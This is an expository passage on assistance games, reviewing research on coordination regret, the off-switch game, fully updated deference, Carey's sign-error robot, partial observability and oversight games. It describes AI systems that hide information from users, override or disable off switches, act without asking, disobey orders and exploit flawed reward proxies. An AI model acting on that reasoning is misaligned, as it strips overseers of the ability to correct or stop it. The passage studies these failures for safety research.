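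An assistant may also hide something to find out what a person likes. If a woman can see that today's coffee is stale, she will take tea even if she usually prefers coffee. If the assistant hides the date on the packet, her choice reveals her usual preference, but she may end up with stale coffee. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences.

The third reason comes from the standard model of noisy choice. Suppose a woman chooses between two routes to work, with the noise level λ set to 1. Dry and wet days are equally common, and the first route is better by 2 on dry days and by 6 on wet ones. If she knows the weather, she picks the worse route on 12% of dry days and 0.2% of wet ones, and loses 0.127 a day on average. If she doesn't, she judges the first route better by 4 on average, picks the worse route on 1.8% of days, and loses 0.072 a day.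 Because she loses less without the forecast, an assistant that assumes this model will hide it from her.

An assistant can hide information without giving the human false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to the state of the world, so they call this interference rather than deception. But real users seldom know an assistant's policy, and a user who catches an assistant hiding something can't tell from that alone whether its goals differ from hers.

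### A theorem about learning to cooperate

The solutions described so far assume that the players have already coordinated. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. The paper presents what they describe as the first provably efficient algorithms for learning to coordinate.

Their game lasts T rounds. In each round the human has a preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, then responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a woman might want coffee, tea or juice each morning, but only be able to signal her robot assistant by tapping the table once or twice. At first the robot has no information about what the taps mean.

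The measure of success is assistance regret. It compares what the two players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned on the same preferences:

R = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward actually received).

If the woman wants coffee on 50 mornings out of 100, tea on 30 and juice on 20, the best pair uses one tap for coffee and two for tea, and scores 80. With α = 1, the players would have to match that score. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α at 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which lowers the target to about 50.6. A robot that ignored the taps and always made coffee would score 50.

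The reason for the lower target is computational. With ten preferences and five actions for each player there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies to compare. The proof avoids going through them in four steps:

1. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the human's best reply is easy to find. It is therefore enough to choose the robot's policy, which is a list with one response for each human action.
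2. Entries in this list have diminishing returns. A response that satisfies tea-drinkers adds less if another entry already satisfies them. Mathematicians call such problems submodular and have fast approximate methods for them.
3. These methods first allow fractional answers, such as one tenth of a response, and then round them at random. Suppose each of ten taps has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the right response for some wish. The fractional answer counts the wish as fully satisfied, but after independent rounding the chance that any tap has the response is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With more taps it falls towards 1 − 1/e.
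4. The human runs this calculation for both players, using her own past preferences, and plays her half. The robot doesn't see the plan. It learns separately, from the rewards, how best to respond to each action. The total regret is then at most the regret of her plan plus the cost of the robot's catching up whenever she changes it, so she must change it rarely and the robot must adapt quickly.

With no prior arrangement, regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithms. It grows only as T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a code and a random sequence of actions. With five actions each and 10,000 rounds, the woman would announce a new plan by playing a sequence of 12 actions and then spell out the robot's new policy in five more. Up to logarithms, no algorithm can improve on this second rate. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round, without constants and logarithms:

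| Rounds played | No prior arrangement, T^(−1/4) | Shared code, T^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The full bounds also contain large factors for the number of actions, which the table omits. With five actions each, and the unstated constants set to 1, both bounds exceed 25 per round after 10,000 rounds. No round can lose more than 1, so at that point the bounds guarantee nothing. They are worst-case limits, and the algorithms may learn much faster. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

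A cleverer algorithm can't raise the 63% either, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Choosing responses for k taps to satisfy as many wishes as possible is a version of the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to pick k sets that together cover as many items as possible. Computer scientists already knew that doing better than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) on this problem is intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with a better factor and shrinking average regret would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

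So the theorem proves only that behaviour converges towards a reduced target. The players might still lose up to 37% of the best pair's full value in every round, forever. And if the scale from 0 to 1 has to include the 10,000-cup kitchen fire, an average regret of 0.01 is a loss of about a hundred cups a morning.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The running time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the list of possible preferences has to be finite and fairly short. If 30 yes-or-no questions describe a person's wishes, the list has about a billion entries. The game also treats every round as separate, so a robot's action in one round can't change what is possible in the next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues name longer interactions as a future extension.

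The proof allows preferences to differ from one round to the next, but nature must fix the whole sequence before play begins, so preferences can't respond to what the players do. To show that this condition matters, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let nature watch the game and choose the preference that the players are least likely to communicate. With ten drinks and nine signals, nature can hold the players to an average reward of one half, while the best code in hindsight would earn at least 0.9. The reduced target is 63% of the best code's reward, or at least about 0.57, so the players' average stays below it however long they play. This doesn't show that learning would fail with real people, who don't change their tastes to defeat a robot. But their tastes do respond to what machines offer them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

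The human has to follow the prescribed algorithm. She must know the reward for every combination of actions, optimise over both players' policies and change her plan only when the algorithm does. A phone could do the calculation for her, but she would first have to tell it what she wants. Requiring her to follow the algorithm assumes she makes no mistakes, which avoids the problem of inferring values from people who do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in 2016, calling it clearly infeasible to program both players with a coordinated policy.

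Finally, the assistant never sees θ, but after each round it observes the reward, the exact number that measures how well the round went for the human. Russell said an environment can't supply this number. If nobody can measure the woman's values, the robot has to use a proxy, such as a rating or a smile, and the proof then applies to the proxy.

Suppose the woman rates sweet coffee at 0.9 and plain coffee at 0.6, but by her own considered standards they are worth 0.4 and 0.7. A robot that learns from the ratings will settle on sweet coffee. Its regret measured by the ratings falls to zero, but its true regret stays at 0.3 a morning. Random errors in the ratings would probably only slow its learning, because they average out, but this error is the same every time, so it doesn't average out.

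The theorem also lacks the safeguard against tampering. Its assistant treats the observed number as reward, not as evidence. If an action raised that number without helping the human, an assistant that had learned successfully would choose it.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Even two perfect reasoners need time to find out that they mean the same thing. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, counted the messages they would have to exchange. In the paper's model, each of N agents has its own prior over the D possible states of a task, and each of M tasks has a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of that value, and rule out states that don't fit the messages they receive. They agree when their estimates differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

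For one task and two agents, the number of messages needed is at most proportional to

D + 1/(ε²δ²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is about a billion. Much of this comes from the agents having different priors. Nayebi cites an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two agents with the same prior need a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), here 1,000, however many states there are. Assistance games assume a shared prior. Nayebi considers this assumption too strong for people and machines, and unlikely to hold even between two people.

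In the general bound, the term that depends on precision grows with the seventh power of the number of agents, so going from two agents to four multiplies it by 128. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that no protocol can reach agreement quickly when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. Agreement takes exponentially longer still when messages are noisy and computing power is limited.

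These figures describe worst cases, in which any state might matter and knowing about one state doesn't help predict another. Nayebi recommends looking for tasks with enough structure to keep the figures from exploding. A person and a machine that exchange estimates until they match may still agree on the wrong value, one that the person would reject after living with the result.

### Building houses without seeing the plans

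The clearest example of how much structure can help is a computer game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set up an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where players build things from blocks. The human sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed. The game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20.

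When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

The paper's method separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to look ahead before it moves. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In tests with a simulated human on houses it had never seen, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

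The researchers also had to choose a simulated human to train the assistant with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. In the table, lower prediction error is better.

| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% |
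| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The model that assumed near-optimal behaviour predicted people's actions poorly. The model based purely on imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined the two approaches.

They then tested the trained assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in random order. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The assistant also learned from corrections: when it had built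 the walls too high and the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that a machine can help with a goal it has to infer, even when there are far too many possible goals to search. Houses resemble one another, so the program can infer a lot from a few blocks. But the experiment doesn't include a proof of convergence. The participants were also copying a plan the researchers had given them, so the true reward was known exactly, and the program could compute it during training by counting wrong blocks.

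Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train chatbots in the same way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly, so a chatbot can be rewarded for fooling them. In the proposed game, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would read the task and judge at the end whether the conversation had accomplished it. Deceiving the simulated user would bring no reward unless it also deceived the judge. The judge's verdict would still be a proxy, though, and if the two models share blind spots, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other.

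## Whether uncertainty keeps a machine willing to be switched off

People may discover that a proxy for human values is wrong only after a machine has started work, so they need a way to stop it. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If a robot wants to serve its owner but isn't sure what she wants, it should take her reaching for the switch as a sign that it is about to make a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds.

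### Three options and one switch

In the game, a robot can take an action worth U to its owner. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to her by announcing its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Its objective is to do what is best for her.

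Suppose the action is booking a non-refundable holiday. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the holiday is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring wins because she allows the holiday if it is good for her and blocks it if it is bad. In general, deferring to an owner who never errs beats the next best option by

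Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first term is how much better deferring is than switching off, and the second is how much better it is than acting. Here they are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never does worse by deferring to such an owner. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, deferring is strictly best.

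The theorem depends on a link between the human's choice and U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring to her would be worth an average of acting and switching off, so it couldn't beat the better of the two. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried adjusting the robot's goal instead of making the robot uncertain about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

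The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. When it is 99% confident that the holiday is good, deferring is worth only 0.2 more than booking at once (9.9 versus 9.7). In the game, asking does not reduce the owner's payoff. If an interruption reduced it by 0.3, the robot would book without asking.

### An owner who sometimes errs

If the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring at 60% confidence is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, which is still better than the alternatives. At 99% confidence, deferring is worth about 8.9 and booking at once is worth 9.7, so the robot stops deferring. Her veto would prevent an expected loss of 0.18 from bad holidays but give up an expected gain of 0.99 from good ones she blocked by mistake. The robot defers only while its confidence is between about 18% and 95%. It switches itself off below that range and books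 without asking her above it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the owner allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the owner's choices follow what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler's choices reveal little about how well the car is driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

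Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but do less good, and the loss grew with the number of actions available to it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that knows its owner is irrational and is too sure of what she wants, and a robot that is too hesitant to be useful.

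A small chance that its owner's answer will mislead it can be enough to stop an assistant from deferring to her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. If her answers were always accurate, she would approve the booking 90% of the time, at an average value of 45, so deferring would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. The assistant might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, which is harder to fix.

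Neth adds that the value of learning depends on the machine maximising expected utility and being certain that it will always update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine with any chance of failing at it will in some situations do best to refuse free information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also lead a machine to refuse information, because new evidence might mislead it. Russell has suggested making machines averse to risk, but some ways of doing so would weaken their reason to ask.

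### Fully updated deference

A robot could also ask for the owner's view without promising to follow it. At 99% confidence, it hears her say no. Since she errs 10% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence only to

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 91.7%.

Booking is then still worth about 7.5, so the robot books the holiday over her objection. Neth points out that learning from someone is different from deferring to her. Although a robot that follows Bayes' rule can't expect to lose by hearing her answer, it can expect to lose by obeying it. Uncertainty therefore keeps the robot willing to be switched off only while the owner can still tell it something it expects to need.

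This protection may disappear as the machine learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives an example with three possible utility functions. An AI system has been pursuing the first when it sees its programmers approach the off switch, and it concludes that the right one must be the second or the third. Suppose, for illustration, that the best compromise between those two is worth 40, and that people would reach 60 if the system shut down and they pursued the right one themselves. Shutting down is then better than carrying on with the compromise. But the system could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If this is worth 95, the system will resist shutdown now because of what it expects to learn later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply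 to Russell's centre by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The argument is informal and concerns very capable systems, but the same problem arises in the holiday example. Suppose the robot is only 60% confident and could check by reading its owner's messages, which give the right answer 95% of the time. Disabling the switch, reading the messages and then deciding is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, compared with 4.6 for deferring to the owner, who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that another source could give it a reason to disable the switch.

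Arbital explains why making a machine believe it can't learn which utility function is right won't keep it deferring to people. The machine has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflects the right function, and in that case it can learn about it by watching them. Uncertainty that no evidence could reduce doesn't help either, because the machine will act on the average of the possibilities, as the kitchen robot does when it must choose a drink without asking.

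### When ceasing to defer is right

A machine that stops deferring may be doing what its owner would want. If 99% is the correct figure, always booking earns her 9,700 over a thousand such holidays, compared with about 8,890 for always deferring to her. Arbital concedes the general point that designers could let the machine improve itself at any speed if they knew how to write a prior that reliably led to people's true values.

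This reply assumes that the prior gives the truth some probability and that the rationality model correctly interprets what people do. If only 600 of the thousand holidays are good but the robot is still 99% confident, always booking loses the owner 2,000, whereas deferring would have earned her 4,600. The robot makes the same calculation whether or not its confidence is justified, so it bypasses people when it is wrongly confident, which is when they most need the switch.

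The smoker's robot was in this position after a hundred lunches. It had ruled out habits, so it gave odds of about 3 × 10¹⁷ to one that he liked smoking. If he tells it to stop buying cigarettes, and it assumes he says the wrong thing 10% of the time, each instruction to stop divides the odds by nine. He would have to give the instruction nineteen times before the robot stopped.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the colour and may watch people closely to find out, but it has no doubt about making paperclips. Safety depends on whether a machine's uncertainty covers the mistake its designers made.

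People's behaviour must also contain enough information to correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that it may not, even when the person is perfectly rational, because the same action can be best for two different goals. For example, a robot might think there is a 90% chance its owner likes two parks equally and a 10% chance she likes only the northern one. She walks north. Someone who liked both would do that half the time, so the probability that she likes only the northern park rises to just 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 18%.

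### Orders the robot can't make sense of

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses a person's orders as evidence of what she wants and decides whether to follow each one. They prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that infers her preferences can do better than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. In their simulations, less rational people eventually gained more from such a robot, although the robot took longer to learn from them.

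All this holds if the robot's model is right. Suppose a coffee robot represents only speed and taste, and its owner orders it to use an old grinder that is slower and makes slightly worse coffee, because it doesn't wake the baby. No weighting of speed and taste makes this the best choice, and Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which acts on its estimate of someone's preferences will never follow such an order. It will treat the order as a mistake. They found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually did as well as possible.

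Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that estimate. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test relies on estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, which considers only how well they explain the orders and ignores the prior. A robot that estimates this way is at least as obedient to a noisily rational person's first order as any other that acts on an estimate. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are, whereas the theoretically best robot may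 not.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a programming error that this test would miss. A person keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the error makes the robot register both as the same action. The robot therefore predicts her choices perfectly and passes. Once the trial period ends, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot can ignore instructions to shut down for ever.

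### A robot with a sign error

Carey's main example is a robot that must choose between a safe option worth 1 to its owner and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. Such a robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, so it prefers that option whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so the owner loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she earned 2 in every other case, she would lose overall.

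Carey then adds an off switch, which the owner can use after the robot has started on the risky option but before the loss:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides for itself whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The switch overrides the robot | Stops | 0.9 |
| The switch overrides the robot, but the robot can route around it | Avoids the switch | Negative |
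| The robot earns a large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so do sound robots | 0 |
| Shutting down pays what continuing would have, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Stops | Positive |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The last two rows use Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which compensates a machine for shutting down so that it has no reason to care whether it shuts down. In Carey's version, the outcome depends on a trivial detail. If the robot could reuse the switch's parts for something slightly useful, it would have a reason to avoid the switch.

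The 10% fault rate is invented, so these cases don't show how common such failures would be. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover them because it requires the robot to have a correct belief about what its owner wants, and a robot with the wrong reward function doesn't have one. A robot that allowed for programming errors might still defer, but Carey argues that reasoning about every possible error is intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the system no incentive to remove it.

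### When the machine knows something the owner doesn't

A robot can have good reason to bypass its owner even if its goals are correct and she never errs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, whose authors include Russell, removed the assumption that she knows everything the robot does. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. The owner knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

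| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal solution. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking, even when its owner is perfectly rational, because she gets a better result on average.

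If the owner can already observe everything the assistant observes, perhaps with less noise, then provably some optimal solution has the assistant always defer. If instead the assistant can observe everything the owner does, some optimal solution provably has it never defer. Between these extremes, giving the owner more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. The extra information helps her make better decisions about the other type, and the pair benefit most from this if the assistant consults her only about that type.

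Communication can solve the problem if the assistant can pass on everything it sees. In the first example, it only has to tell her "legacy" or "modern". She can then run the code only when it works, so the assistant always defers and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a capable AI system may know far more than it could ever explain to a person, and Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant say somewhat more can make it defer less. They still assume one decision, free feedback and a shared goal.

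### Learning when to ask

Repeated decisions let an AI system and a human learn when oversight is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an existing AI system that proposes an action at every step. A control layer chooses whether to let it act ("play") or ask the human, who simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and they choose to oversee. If the layer plays, nobody can intervene, so safety depends entirely on the layer's incentive to ask.

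Overman and Bayati prove that if switching from asking to playing in some situation benefits the AI, it can't make the human worse off. The guarantee has two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that one shared function Φ records every gain or loss that either player can cause for themselves by changing their own policy. The human's value can then be written as

V_H = Φ + D,

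where D depends only on the AI's policy. The second condition is that D must not fall when the AI stops asking. If the AI gains by playing, Φ has risen or stayed the same, and since D hasn't fallen, neither has V_H. Someone who values being consulted for its own sake may not meet the second condition.

The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the human and the AI the same reward. The theorem is then true by definition, since whatever raises one player's value raises the other's. Overman and Bayati also allow each player's reward to differ from a common one by up to κ per step. The human's loss from such a switch is then at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit is 40. The penalty for a safety violation in their simulation is 50, so even a small difference in rewards can allow a loss almost as large as that penalty.

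The stronger result requires people to list the unsafe actions in each state. The shared reward then penalises those actions and applies a smaller penalty for asking and for overseeing. If some pair of policies is completely safe, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the penalty for asking and overseeing alone without giving up safety. The list specifies safety rather than everything people value, and the guarantee depends on the list's accuracy.

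In a simulated grid, Overman and Bayati trained a program to reach a goal and then placed lava on its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players came to intervene on about 28% of steps. In a second experiment, two language models learned to coordinate oversight at risky points in 144 tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions didn't make clear who the guests were. One of the models played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how real overseers would behave.

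The theorems don't ensure that learning will find the safe policies. In a one-step example, stepping into lava carries a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carry penalties of 0.1 each. If the AI plays and the human trusts, they lose 50. If the AI asks but the human still trusts, or the human oversees but the AI still plays, they lose 50.1. If the AI asks and the human oversees, they lose only 0.2. Playing and trusting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing alone. The convergence result that Overman and Bayati rely on guarantees only that learning will approach some Nash equilibrium, which could be this one.

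## Whether mostly right values prevent serious harm

If people can't count on a machine to let them stop it, their safety depends on how well it has learned what they value. Russell's last premise in 2015 was that a machine that gets the basics of human values right cannot be very harmful. But he told Quanta Magazine that he didn't know whether smarter machines would need ever better values.

Whether having "the basics right" prevents serious harm depends largely on what the phrase means. It could describe a machine that is slightly wrong about everything, badly wrong about a few things, or unaware of something people care about.

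### A small error in every situation

The premise is at its strongest when the error is small everywhere. Let R be the true reward function and R̂ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than e, whatever the state and action. Over an unlimited future with discount factor γ, these differences add up to at most e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ), so the true and learned values of any policy are at most that far apart. Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best under R̂. Then

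V_R(π̂) ≥ V_R̂(π̂) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V_R̂(π*) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V_R(π*) − 2e/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps switch between the two reward functions, and each adds e/(1 − γ) to the bound. The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π̂ under R̂. A machine that optimises the learned reward therefore loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

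The bound already assumes a perfect optimiser, so greater intelligence can't make the result worse. If the condition holds, the answer to Russell's question is that machines don't need better values as they become more intelligent.

However, the 2 is an expected loss, which could be a 4% chance of losing 50. The bound is also weak when most of what people value comes rarely. Suppose a woman repeatedly saves for 1,000 days to take a holiday worth 1 to her, for an average gain of 0.001 a day. Her assistant has learned the value of the holiday correctly, but it also gives a reward of 0.002 for each day on which she has the full sum in the bank. It therefore scores higher on its own objective if it never lets her spend the money. This is consistent with the bound, because an error of 0.002 a day permits an average loss of 0.004 a day, four times her average gain from the holidays. *Misalignment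 from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for something people want only as a means can lead to severe misalignment.

The machine must also predict the effects of its actions correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a machine with an imperfect model of the world will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if it can choose from a large enough set. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which such mistakes stay below a chosen size, so a machine with an imperfect model can be safer if it doesn't plan too far ahead.

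The most important condition is that the error must be limited everywhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that some earlier research assumed such a limit for every state and action. A learner can't establish that limit from behaviour alone, because it has no data about situations that nobody has been in.

### Right almost everywhere

Suppose a robot distinguishes 1,000 situations and has learned the exact reward for 999 of them. The last is a house full of gas, which the robot values at 1 and its owner values at 0. The robot's average error is only 0.001. If no other situation is worth more than 0.9, and the robot can fill the house with gas and keep it that way, it will do so. Its owner then gets nothing instead of up to 90. The bound still holds, but e is now 1, so the bound permits a loss of 200, which is more than the owner could lose.

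Testing a hundred randomly chosen situations would miss the error nine times out of ten. The robot finds it easily because it searches for the situation with the highest learned reward.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves general results showing that a machine with mostly right values can still cause serious harm. In its example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. A machine that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will cause it. This machine's values match people's for 75% of the settings. With ten switches, a machine with one such error would match people's values for about 99.9% of the settings.

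If people regard no state as perfect, meaning that none has the top value of 1, there is always a proxy that is wrong about only one state and is certain to lead to the worst one. If people regard some states as perfect, such a proxy must undervalue all of them as well as overvalue the worst state. If 200 of 1,000 states are perfect, for example, it must be wrong about at least 201. With fewer errors, the machine might still rate the worst state as highly as the perfect ones, and it could then choose the worst.

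Cross and colleagues show that, in a continuous world, no limit on the average error is strict enough to prevent serious harm. For any human value function and any permitted average error, they can add a spike to the learned function at the state people like least. The spike can be so narrow that the error test almost never samples it, but a powerful optimiser still ends up at that state.

These theorems show that such proxies exist, but not that training will produce them. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible function, which their model doesn't specify. Learned errors are also systematic, since a robot that mistakes a habit for a preference will make the same mistake wherever the habit appears.

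### When the objective leaves something out

In 2014, Russell warned about objectives that omit things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this warning into a theorem. To illustrate, suppose a robot divides €10,000 between a household's comfort and its savings, and a unit of either costs €1,000. A shortage of either good causes harm. The harm is 1 when the household has none of that good, halves with each unit it gains and doubles with each unit it loses, including units of debt. The robot's objective includes only comfort.

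| Comfort | Savings | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | −5 | 32 |
| 20 | −10 | 1,024 |

The household starts in the first row, and at first the robot makes it better off. Beyond the second row, each further unit of comfort costs more than it is worth, but the robot keeps buying comfort until the savings are gone and then borrows until the bank refuses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot reaches a stable state, every good omitted from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could convert more of that good into the goods it counts.

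Driving a good to its minimum isn't always disastrous. A bank that allowed no overdraft would limit the harm here to about 1. The main theorem states when the loss has no limit. It assumes that people always want more of each good, that the goods compete for limited resources, and that the robot gets as close as possible to the maximum of its objective. Two further conditions then matter:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
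- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. If comfort and savings were perfect substitutes, the first condition would fail, and the robot would do no harm by exchanging one for the other. But people usually value a good more as it becomes scarce, so the condition is realistic for many goods. In a second example, a website's utility depends on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Whichever two of the four its recommendation system optimised, total utility ended up lower than it began.

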